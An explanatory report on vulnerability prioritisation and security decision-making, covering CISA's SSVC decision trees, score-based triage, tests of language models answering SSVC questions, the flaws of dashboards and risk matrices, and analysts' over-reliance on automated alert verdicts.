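| Exploitation | Whether attackers are known to have used the flaw | None, Public proof of concept, Active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker could reliably automate an attack, from finding targets to exploiting them | No, Yes |
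| Technical impact | How much control the attacker gains over the vulnerable component | Partial, Total |
| Mission and well-being | How much the organisation's work and the public depend on the component | Low, Medium, High |

Exploitation covers only what people know today, unlike EPSS, which makes a forecast. "Public proof of concept" means exploit code is public or the method is well known. "Active" requires credible public reporting that attackers have used the flaw.

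To decide whether a vulnerability is Automatable, the analyst checks the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. The answer is No if there is an effective barrier at any step, so a flaw that requires the attacker to log in first usually gets a No.

Technical impact covers only the effect on the component that contains the flaw. A flaw that leaks an administrator's password counts as Total if the password gives full control. A flaw that can only crash the component counts as Partial, even if the component is a relay that protects a power line. The last decision point covers the damage from a blackout.

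That last answer combines two others, the component's role in essential functions and the harm a compromise could do. It is High if an essential function relies directly on the component, or if a compromise could do irreversible harm such as killing several people. It is Low if both the role and the harm are minimal, and Medium otherwise. CISA wrote these definitions from the viewpoint of an agency watching over many organisations, so a single company has to adapt them. For example, a component counts as "supporting" only if it supports the essential functions of two or more entities.

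With three, two, two and three possible answers, there are 36 combinations. CISA's table assigns each one to an outcome.

| Outcome | What CISA recommends | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Fix within standard update timelines and reassess if new information appears | 18 |
| Track* | Fix within standard update timelines but watch more closely for changes | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix sooner than the standard timelines | 10 |
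| Act | Involve supervisors and leadership and fix as soon as possible | 4 |

Track and Track* have the same patching timeline, so the tree's four labels amount to three levels of urgency. All four routes to Act require active exploitation. A flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting can reach Attend only if the mission and well-being rating is High. CISA also tells analysts to record whether a fix exists and how disruptive it would be to install, but this information doesn't change the outcome.

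### One flaw in two organisations

Suppose attackers are using the file-transfer flaw from the first section, they need a login to do so, and success gives them full control of the server. The first three answers are then Active, No and Total for every organisation that runs the product.

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes two invented organisations, a power company that is its country's only supplier and a leisure centre in a small town. Suppose the power company uses the product to send settings to its substations. It can't run the grid properly without them, so mission and well-being is High, and the official table gives Act. If the leisure centre uses the same product to share its swimming timetable, mission and well-being is Low, and the table gives Track. A supermarket chain rated Medium would get Attend.

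Changing one of the other three answers at a time shows which facts matter most to each organisation.

| Answers | Power company | Leisure centre |
|---|---|---|
| Active, No, Total | Act | Track |
| Exploitation is only a public proof of concept | Attend | Track |
| No exploitation and no proof of concept | Track* | Track |
| Automatable is Yes | Act | Attend |
| Technical impact is Partial | Attend | Track |

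The power company's analyst should check the reports of exploitation carefully, because the outcome drops to Attend if they are wrong. Whether attackers can automate the attack makes no difference there. At the leisure centre, automation is the only one of these three answers that can change the outcome. The answer was No because attackers need a login, but CISA points out that a login is no barrier if another unpatched flaw on the system easily gives a remote attacker an account. Such a flaw could move the leisure centre from Track to Attend.

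The tree also leaves a record of the reasons for a decision. If attackers break into the leisure centre's server three months later, a reviewer can use the four answers and their dates to see whether the analyst misjudged the login barrier, the facts changed after the decision, or every answer was right but the table led to the wrong action. The reviewer couldn't tell from a CVSS score of 8.8 alone why somebody chose to wait.

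CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, so an analyst who doesn't know chooses the most reasonable assumption based on past events. In the record, that assumption looks the same as a verified fact unless the analyst also writes down the evidence. CISA asks for time stamps on the exploitation answer, and a team could add a sentence of evidence to each of the four answers.

### CISA's second tree

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the directive as a move away from CVSS severity scores. CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's vulnerability coordination centre, turns the directive into an SSVC tree in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

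The new tree has four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate exploitation, and whether exploitation gives them total control. There are 16 possible combinations of answers, and the resulting action depends almost entirely on how many answers are yes.

| Yes answers | Deadline |
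|---|---|
| None | Next major system upgrade |
| One | 14 days for a KEV listing, 60 days for exposure or automation, next upgrade for total control |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 days if the two are automation and total control |
| Three or four | 3 days |

Agencies must also check for a break-in when a flaw is in the catalogue, gives total control and is either exposed or automatable. CISA's reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, is that a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

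This tree leaves out mission, which separated Act from Track in the 2022 tree. If the power company and the leisure centre were federal agencies and both had the file-transfer server exposed to the internet, both would have three days to patch it and look for intruders, assuming CISA had listed the flaw. If neither server were exposed, both would have 14 days.

CISA's two trees therefore lead to different actions for the same flaw. Under the 2022 tree, the leisure centre could leave an actively exploited flaw until its usual update. Under the 2026 tree, no flaw in the KEV catalogue can wait more than 14 days. Both trees show their questions openly, but the policy is in the table that maps answers to actions, and an analyst who only fills in the answers may never notice that policy. A security leader who adopts either tree should check the whole table for rows the organisation would disagree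 with.

In its new tree, CISA deliberately put machines at the edge of the network ahead of those inside it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). The agency explained that attackers who are already inside tend to use stolen passwords and weak configurations more than product flaws, so it recommends other defences there, such as dividing up the network. That reasoning may not suit a company whose internal machines are old and whose staff all share one network.

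The new tree is also easier to fill in. CISA can answer three of the four questions centrally, so each agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. The mission question takes more judgement, but an organisation can usually answer it once per system and reuse the answer for every new flaw.

### A tree made of scores

Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, built a tree that a script can run without any local information. It first checks whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. A flaw that meets neither condition waits for the standard patching cycle. One that meets either condition becomes urgent if its CVSS score is at least 7.0, and otherwise goes on a list for monitoring. Urgent flaws in the catalogue need a fix within days, and other urgent flaws within two to four weeks.

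The researchers tested the tree on 28,377 vulnerabilities published between April 2022 and April 2023. They checked its results against 90 flaws that security vendors had publicly reported as exploited. They call precision "efficiency" and recall "coverage". The KEV and EPSS counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Rule | Flaws marked urgent | Exploited flaws caught | Precision | Recall |
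|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 16,182 | 81 of 90 | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | about 900 | 44 of 90 | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| KEV catalogue only | about 105 | 78 of 90 | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| Chaining tree | about 850 | 77 of 90 | 9.1% | 85.6% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that their tree is 18 times as efficient as CVSS and cuts the urgent workload by about 95%. Both claims are true, but the KEV catalogue alone did better on both measures. A team that patched only the flaws in the catalogue would have caught one more exploited flaw with about an eighth of the work.

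They also claim that combining KEV and EPSS finds 48 exploited vulnerabilities that neither source captures individually. Their own breakdown contradicts this, because 41 of the 48 were in the KEV catalogue and the other 7 had high EPSS scores. Adding EPSS to the catalogue gained only seven vulnerabilities, and the CVSS cut-off then removed eight.

This doesn't prove that the KEV catalogue is enough, because CISA and the security vendors both record attacks that have become public, so the catalogue was likely to match this answer key. Shimizu and Hashimoto cite earlier research by Jacobs and colleagues, who used commercial data on 6.4 million exploitation events. In that data, the catalogue caught only 5.9% of the exploited flaws, while EPSS at the same threshold caught 82%. The ranking of the methods depends on whose record of attacks the researcher uses.

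The timing also favoured the catalogue. The researchers took both the KEV list and the EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the end of the period. By then, CISA had had up to a year to list flaws that attackers were already using, while the EPSS scores forecast exploitation over the following month. The test shows how well each rule recognises past exploitation, but gives little indication of how much warning a team would have had.

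The cut-offs have the same problems as the scores they are based on. EPSS changes daily, so a severe flaw can move from the standard cycle to the urgent list overnight because its score rose from 0.087 to 0.088. CVSS scores depend on the rater. For example, an attacker might exploit a flaw over the internet by getting a user to click once, causing a serious loss of integrity but no other harm. The flaw scores 6.5 if the rater leaves Scope unchanged and 7.4 if the rater marks it as changed. Raters in the study by Wunder and colleagues often disagreed about that metric, and here the disagreement would decide whether the team patches an exploited flaw urgently or just watches it.

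The CVSS cut-off removed eight exploited flaws. Shimizu and Hashimoto consider most of them suitable for lower priority, because attackers needed local access or a user's help. They concede that the tree may have wrongly demoted two, which were reachable over a network and had scores of 6.5 and 5.9.

### Would two raters give the same answers?

Analysts using a decision tree have no arithmetic to disagree about, but they can still disagree about the answers to its questions. CISA's guide includes no figures on how often two analysts agree, and some of its definitions leave a lot to the analyst's judgment. For example, answering No to Automatable means only that the analyst can't sketch a plausible way through all four steps of an attack, and someone with more experience of attacking systems might find one.

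Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, compared published SSVC answers for nine vulnerabilities with answers from language models. They combined the ratings of three models and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. Of the 36 answers, 27 matched, but the nine differences were spread across eight vulnerabilities, so only one vulnerability matched on all four decision points. The sample is too small to estimate a rate of agreement, but it shows that occasional differences can affect most assessments.

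Two of the three flaws with a published answer of Active were reassessed as Public proof of concept. Mansour Bahar and Wazan explain that attackers had lost interest in them since the original assessments. CISA's guide is unclear about whether that justifies the change. It says the question concerns the present state of exploitation, but it defines Active as evidence that attackers *have used* the flaw, and that evidence remains after the attacks stop. In the power company's case, this difference in interpretation would change the decision from Act to Attend.

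Al Haddad and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 384 vulnerabilities that CISA had already assessed. They gave the descriptions to four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1), using 12 styles of prompt and repeating every question three times. The prompts also assigned the models a role at the power company, the supermarket chain or the leisure centre. This took 165,888 queries. The models gave an answer for each of the four decision points, and ordinary code then looked up the outcome, so the researchers could trace a wrong recommendation to the answer that caused it.

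They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The highest scores from any combination of model and prompt were 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automatable, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission and well-being, all from Gemini. Prompts that included worked examples generally did best. Because these are the top results from many combinations, a team that picks a model and prompt without testing them should expect lower scores.

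The low score for mission and well-being, 0.43, is partly due to how the test was built. CISA's data contain no answers for this decision point, so the researchers assigned one to each organisation, such as High for every flaw at the power company. But CISA's question is about the vulnerable component. A model that gave a lower answer for a flaw in the power company's newsletter software would be following the guide correctly, yet would be marked wrong. Even so, the score is not much better than guessing, which would get about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common.

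Reasonable answers to the separate questions can still produce poor recommendations. A rater who gets each of four questions right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Some wrong answers don't change the recommendation, because half of the combinations lead to Track. In the power company scenario, though, the models' recommendations hardly agreed with those based on CISA's answers (Cohen's kappa was between 0.06 and 0.10). DeepSeek did better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, reaching "fair" agreement.

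All four models recommended too much urgency more often than too little. Gemini was the only one with more correct recommendations than overly urgent ones (about 22,200 to 11,900), but it also gave the most recommendations that were not urgent enough. In the power company scenario, mission and well-being was already High, so the excess urgency must have come from the other three decision points. A team that relied on these models would spend its time and its managers' attention on flaws that could wait, much as it would with a CVSS threshold.

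To limit cost, the researchers chose four inexpensive models and left out the premium ones of the time. All four are now well behind the leading models, so the results don't show how well a current model would do. The difficulty with mission and well-being may outlast the other difficulties, because no public description of a flaw explains what a particular server does for a particular company.

### Coarse labels and old answers

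Four labels are too few to rank a long list of vulnerabilities. Hellsten and colleagues found that 94% of the records from their model power grid ended up in Track, and a team with 600 vulnerabilities under one label still has to decide which to fix first. CISA would presumably reply that most vulnerabilities should wait. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that when CISA analysed one large agency under the 2026 tree, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The coarse labels do little harm if the tree picks the right 1%.

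A team can also use a score to sort the flaws within each label. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, a threat research group, argues in Help Net Security that organisations should also consider EPSS when they decide how fast to patch. Sorting within labels keeps the deadline tied to local circumstances, and a small change in the score only moves a flaw up or down within its group.

Out-of-date information is harder to deal with, because the tree leads to an equally definite instruction whether its answers are from this morning or last year. If an administrator temporarily opens a test server to the internet and forgets to close it, the recorded answer for exposure is wrong for every flaw on that server. The 2026 directive requires agencies to keep finding and tagging every machine that outsiders can reach. A smaller organisation without an accurate list of its machines would have to build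 one before the tree could help much.

The answers about the flaws themselves can also be wrong or late. A law firm's alert, Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, warns that information on automation and attacker control may be incomplete or hard to verify. It adds that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch. It also calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

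Recent patching records support that last concern. CISA officials cited a Verizon report that found organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Federal agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the three-day deadline.

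## Do dashboards help security leaders decide?

A CISO with three days to fix a flaw needs to know how many machines still lack the patch, and will usually look for the answer on a dashboard. The CISO's dashboard totals cases from the whole organisation, so it loses the detail about individual cases that analysts see on theirs.

| Display | User | Decision it serves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
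| Timeline | Analyst | Whether several alerts belong to one attack | Anything no sensor recorded |
| Network graph | Analyst | Which machines to cut off | The order of events, and what each machine does for the business |
| Ranked queue | Analyst | Which alert to open next | The reasons for the ranking, and alerts that a filter removed |
| Trend line | CISO | Whether to add staff or change detection rules | Whether the attacks changed or only the rules |
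| Exposure total | CISO | Where to spend repair time | Which machines matter most, and any the scanner missed |
| Heat map | CISO | Which risks to pay to reduce | Differences between risks of the same colour |
| Service target, such as alerts closed within an hour | CISO | Whether the team or an outside supplier is keeping up | Whether the verdicts were right |

A CISO watching a graph of daily alert totals would probably have missed the 2021 break-in at NCSA. The break-in set off roughly 1,100 alerts, and an analyst who put them in order could follow the attacker step by step. But NCSA's monitoring raised at least 24,000 alerts a day, so even if all 1,100 had come on one day, they would have made up less than 5% of that day's total.

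Researchers have paid more attention to displays for analysts than to displays for security leaders. *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (2021) covers 54 publications. Most are aimed at operational staff, and there is a clear lack of displays for managers and senior decision-makers. Most show threats, but few show the impact of an attack or the plans for responding to it, both of which a CISO needs when deciding how to spend a budget.

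### From information to a choice

Herbert Simon's model of decision making has three stages. In the intelligence stage a person gathers and analyses information, in the design stage they come up with options, and in the choice stage they compare the options and pick one. A CISO can see from a trend line that the backlog of alerts is growing. The CISO could then hire two analysts, let an AI agent close some alerts or switch off a noisy rule, but the trend line doesn't list these options or show the downsides of each.

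In *From Information to Choice*, Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023) examined how far visualisation tools support design and choice. They searched the main visualisation journals and conferences for papers with "decision" in the title or abstract, and kept 88 that presented a tool for human decisions.

| What the tool offers | Tools |
|---|---|
| Any tool in the review | 88 |
| Its designers claim that it supports decision making | 60 |
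| It shows at least some of the options | 27 |
| The user can add options | 11 |
| It fully shows how much weight each criterion carries | 7 |

The other 33 tools only helped people explore data, although their designers claimed the tools supported decisions. One was a cybersecurity tool that helped users find and investigate unusual sequences of actions but didn't help them choose a response.

The weights given to different criteria can decide which option wins. Oral and colleagues give the example of a city planner comparing a new highway with better public transport. The highway scores 3 for environmental impact, 8 for cost and 9 for congestion, while public transport scores 7, 5 and 6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, public transport wins by 6.2 to 5.7. If the weights for environment and cost were swapped, the highway would win by 6.7 to 5.8. A CISO and a finance director who could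 see their scores and weights laid out this way might find that they agree about the facts and differ only on how much each criterion matters.

The review counted features and did not test whether any tool improved decisions. It looked only at research papers, so its counts don't cover the dashboards that security vendors sell, but Oral and colleagues cite an earlier study in which decision-makers named 940 commercial tools, none of which was a visualisation tool for making decisions.

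Even a well-designed dashboard can measure the wrong things once an organisation's goals change. *DARE* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2026) points out that people often struggle to define their objectives and maintain their metrics, even in structured settings. For example, if a company buys a group of hospitals, its CISO must now consider patient safety, which the existing dashboard won't include.

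### What researchers measured

*Visualization Evaluation for Cyber Security* (Staheli, Yu and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 130 papers from the first ten years of VizSec, a research conference on security visualisation, and found that only 49 included any evaluation.

| What the evaluation covered | Papers |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the features | 27 |
| Ease of use and learning | 16 |
| Whether the display produced insights | 15 |
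| Performance on a set task | 14 |
| User experience or preference | 11 |
| Mental workload | 3 |
| Effect on collaboration | 2 |

Most of the 130 papers measured whether a display was useful or easy to use, and only 14 measured how well people performed a task with it. An analyst could like a network graph and learn it in minutes but still disconnect the wrong server.

None of the papers followed users over a long period. Staheli and colleagues explain that SOCs restrict access and often forbid recording, and that managers struggle to justify the analysts' time. The "case studies" in many papers only showed how someone might use the tool, without real users or real data.

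The survey ends in 2013, but evidence still seems to be scarce. *State-of-the-Art in Software Security Visualization* (2025) notes a lack of comprehensive studies of which techniques work. Controlled experiments are possible, however. Secure Decisions' *WhyViz Phase II Summary Report* (2019) describes an online system for testing security displays on working defenders and students who enter cybersecurity competitions. That project concerned the early stages of incident handling, which is an analyst's job.

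A good test of a CISO's dashboard would give one group of security leaders the dashboard and another group the same facts in plain text, then compare how many in each group made the better decision. Researchers have run a similar experiment on the risk matrix, a common part of executive reports, but with members of the public.

### How a risk matrix puts risks in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes three to eight bands per axis as typical. Each cell usually has a colour, and a coloured matrix on a security dashboard is often called a heat map.

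Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a company rates a yearly likelihood of 10% to 50% as Medium and anything above that as High, and rates a loss of $100,000 to $1 million as Medium. A risk with Medium likelihood and Medium loss is yellow, and one with High likelihood and Medium loss is red.

| | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
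|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll fraud by email | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Red |
| Ransomware on the file servers | 40% | $900,000 | $360,000 | Yellow |

A CISO who works through the red risks first will deal with the fraud before the ransomware, even though ransomware costs the company four times as much in an average year.

A published risk matrix can also give a lower rating to the leak that loses more fuel overall. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the size of each spill decides the rating. The matrix rates the first leak Medium and the second High, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second only ten.

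Moving the boundaries doesn't solve the problem. In the company's matrix, an 80% chance of losing $250,000 is red and a 40% chance of losing $500,000 is yellow, though both average $200,000 a year. On a graph, the combinations that average $200,000 form a downward-sloping curve. Because the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, the curve cuts through cells wherever the boundaries are.

Cox therefore looked for a matrix that at least gets the extremes right, with every red risk larger than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a red cell then can't share an edge with a green one. Cox also requires that a steadily rising risk pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, and that equal risks get the same colour at the extremes. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three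 grid meets all these rules. The high-likelihood, high-impact cell is red, every cell in the lowest band of either axis is green, and the rest are yellow.

In that scheme every unlikely risk is green, no matter how damaging. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds. A risk with likelihood 0.3 and impact 0.9 is then green, while one with 0.4 for both is yellow, even though likelihood times impact is 0.27 for the green risk and only 0.16 for the yellow one. A CISO who worries mainly about rare disasters would find this matrix close to useless.

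Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can do worse than random guessing when the likely risks are small and the unlikely ones large. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* calls this mix of risks common in terrorism assessments. It is probably common in security too, since most organisations get phishing emails every day and very few lose their whole network.

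Some organisations number the bands and multiply the numbers, which adds another problem because the ranking can depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. If 5 is the worst band, a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8 and ranks below a risk with 3 for both, which scores 9. If 1 is the worst band instead, the two risks still score 8 and 9, but the lower score now ranks first. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) lists ranking reversal among the flaws of risk matrices. Krisper's explanation is that the numbers are only labels for an order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

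### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as a concise way to present complex risks and a quick way to get results in a workshop. In reply to Cox, Talbot says the criticisms are valid for poorly designed matrices. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who tested Cox's argument on a public health case, agree that a matrix can promote useful discussion.

The matrix gives people from different departments a shared language. Suppose a finance director rates the impact of ransomware as High and an engineer rates it as Low. When they compare reasons, they discover that the engineer is assuming the backups work, though nobody has tested them since spring. This discussion helps the participants even if the matrix ranks risks badly, but a board that sees only the finished heat map misses it.

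Talbot's point about design is only partly convincing. Better bands can reduce the number of errors, but any grid of rectangular cells will cut across the curves of equal risk. A more promising approach is to base the colours on real probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes this for public hazard warnings, partly because forecasters have had no objective way to check matrix-based warnings against what happened.

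### Testing the matrix on people

For *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. The first had 1,426 participants, representative of the UK population by age and sex. The researchers randomly gave each person information about imaginary flood risks in one of four forms: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones about comparing risks or ways of reducing them.

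Answering the harder questions depended on noticing that each likelihood band was about five times higher than the one below it. If the impact is the same, moving a risk from the 5–25% band to the 1–5% band removes far more risk than moving one from 1–5% to 0.2–1%, even though both moves look the same on a standard matrix.

*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu about the research, reports that people got 7 of the 18 comparisons right with a standard matrix and 11 with a redesigned one. The redesigned matrix had cells that increased in size and labels that rose in multiples instead of counting 1, 2, 3. The experiments also showed that a matrix is not always better than plain text.

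Security leaders might read graphs better than the public, but expertise may help less than one would hope. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for linear scales.

Colour also affects decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu found that people preferred reductions that changed a risk's colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. In the ransomware example, suppose the CISO can afford one of two projects. One cuts the likelihood of payroll fraud from 60% to 45%, which turns it from red to yellow and saves $22,500 a year. The other cuts the likelihood of ransomware from 40% to 15% and saves $225,000, but the risk stays yellow. A CISO who wants fewer red cells in the next board report will choose the fraud project. The leaflet recommends leaving colour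 out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

*Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports evidence that people take darker colours to mean more risk. In an earlier study, people underestimated wildfire risk when the map used transparency to show risk levels.

### When missing data looks like safety

A company's scanner reaches 700 of its 1,000 laptops and finds the latest patch on 665 of them. The dashboard therefore shows 95% of laptops as patched, and the tile is green because the target is 90%. Nobody knows whether the other 300 have the patch, so the true figure could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. It is probably below 95%, because laptops that rarely connect to the company network tend to miss both the scan and the update.

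Averages can hide a serious failure. If analysts close 99 alerts in ten minutes each and one in 50 hours, the average is about 40 minutes, which meets a one-hour target even though the slow alert may have been the only real attack. Alerts that nobody opens have no closing time, so a team can also lower its average by ignoring the difficult ones.

Cut-offs hide how far a value is above or below them. If the target is to patch flaws within 30 days, a company with 500 open flaws that are all 29 days old has a green tile on its dashboard. If the flaws are still open two days later, the tile is red, although the company's security has hardly changed.

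The most misleading green tile on a dashboard may be one that depends on a count of alerts. A broken sensor sends no alerts, just like a working sensor on a quiet network, so both look safe unless the software checks that data are still arriving. A separate colour for "unknown" would help, but a large organisation always has gaps in its data, and leaders would soon ignore a dashboard that mostly showed "unknown". Printing the coverage beside the result, as in "95% of the 700 laptops checked", takes little space and is harder to misread.

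### A panel for one decision

The panel below illustrates an untested design, using invented figures. It concerns the file-transfer flaw from earlier sections. The CISO has to decide whether to patch the affected servers tonight, which would interrupt the business, or wait for Saturday's maintenance window.

| Item | What the CISO sees |
|---|---|
| Servers with the flaw | 40 confirmed, possibly 46 |
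| Open to the internet | 5 confirmed, possibly 11 |
| Age and coverage of the data | Nine-day-old scan that reached 40 of 46 servers |
| Loss from a break-in | $0.5 million to $3 million |
| Recommendation | Block outside access to all 46 tonight and patch on Saturday |
| What would change it | Customers need access before Saturday, or the logs show signs of a break-in |

A second table compares the options by expected cost, which is the cost of the work plus the chance of a break-in multiplied by the loss. For waiting, this ranges from 2% of $0.5 million to 15% of $3 million.

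| Option | Cost of the work | Chance of a break-in before Saturday | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tonight | $40,000–60,000 | Close to zero | $40,000–60,000 |
| Block access, patch on Saturday | $5,000 | 0.2–1% | $6,000–35,000 |
| Wait until Saturday | None extra | 2–15% | $10,000–450,000 |

A single estimate for waiting, such as a 5% chance of losing $1 million, would give an expected loss of $50,000, making waiting look no worse than patching tonight. The range shows that waiting could cost nine times as much. Blocking access is the cheapest option at both ends of the range, but a dashboard that only coloured the flaw red would not have shown that option.

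The CISO can also see which estimate to question. With a possible loss of $3 million and an outage costing $40,000, patching tonight becomes the better choice if the chance of a break-in after blocking access is above about 1.2%:

(40,000 − 5,000) / 3,000,000 = 0.012

The analysts' highest estimate is 1%, so the margin is small. Before accepting the recommendation, the CISO should ask how an attacker might reach the servers from inside the network.

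The ranges come from the analysts' judgement, because an EPSS score doesn't describe the risk to any one company. If the analysts are overconfident, the panel will make a bad guess look rigorous. The panel also takes time to prepare, so it suits a few expensive decisions better than a list of 600 flaws. A team that records its estimates could later compare them with what happened, but it would need many decisions to learn whether its 2% to 15% range was about right.

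## Why do people follow or ignore automated advice?

A CISO who reads "block outside access tonight and patch on Saturday" can accept the recommendation or spend an hour checking the estimates behind it. An analyst faces the same choice many times a shift, whenever an AI agent gives a verdict of "harmless". Psychologists studied this choice in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals long before SOCs used language models.

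*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, where people fail to monitor the automation properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering how well people can do the work that remains. A SOC does this if it buys an agent to investigate alerts and then has analysts approve its verdicts, without considering whether anyone can do that well for eight hours. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

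### Accepting advice that is wrong

One explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated task poorly. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that attention explains both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. For example, an analyst on the phone to a server administrator is unlikely to be watching what the agent closes.

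According to *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, missing advice exposes complacency because the person has to notice something without a prompt, while wrong advice triggers automation bias because the person has to reject the tool's prompt.

People may also follow a tool's advice because they believe its judgment is better than their own. Deferring to an agent that has searched a million log lines in a few seconds is often sensible, because it has processed more evidence than the analyst has. But analysts go wrong when they assume the agent is also better at judging facts it never had, such as whether the payroll department really asked a contractor to log in on Sunday.

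Accepting the agent's verdict also saves effort. To check it, an analyst has to open several consoles and read raw logs, and usually reaches the same conclusion.

Finally, people feel less responsible for a decision when they share it. An analyst may assume that the tool, or the senior analyst next in line, will catch a mistake. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch 60% of a tool's errors. Together they catch 84%. If they become less careful because they rely on each other, and each catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

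### False alarms and lost trust

People who have heard too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites work by Sorkin and Woods suggesting that a person with an alarm does better than a person without one only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

When the danger is rare, most alarms are false, as with the example detector in the first section. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows the same for cars, where even a sensitive detector will mostly warn of crashes that would not have happened. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

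People who trust an alarm act when it sounds and relax when it is silent. False alarms mainly make them less willing to act, while misses mainly make them less willing to relax. Analysts in a security operations center see every false alarm they investigate but hardly any of the misses, so they will learn to distrust the tool's alarms much faster than they learn to worry when it is silent. The same team could easily ignore a noisy detection rule and over-rely on an agent that closes alerts quietly.

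### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this behaviour looks less like a bias once checking has a price. Suppose an analyst will accept the tool's verdict unless a check shows that it is wrong. The check pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the tool is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. The left side multiplies p by d because a check helps only if the tool is wrong and the analyst finds the error. The formula assumes that checks never overturn a correct verdict, so it tends to overstate the value of checking.

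In the two invented cases below, an agent has declared an alert harmless, and an analyst's time costs $60 an hour.

| | Odd login on an office laptop | New administrator account on the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong (p) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a check reveals it (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $15 (15 minutes) | $60 (one hour) |
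| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | $12 | $1,500 |

The analyst should check the payroll alert and skip the laptop alert. If 10,000 laptop alerts arrive in a year, checking them all would cost $150,000 and prevent six losses worth $120,000 in total, but would still miss the other four errors.

A SOC that skips these checks can still be safer than it was with a worse tool. Suppose last year's agent was wrong about 1% of the laptop alerts. Each check was then worth $120, and the analysts did them all but still missed 40 of the 100 errors. With the better agent and no checks, ten errors get through. An auditor who looked only at the analysts' behaviour would count all ten as over-reliance, even though fewer attacks succeed than before.

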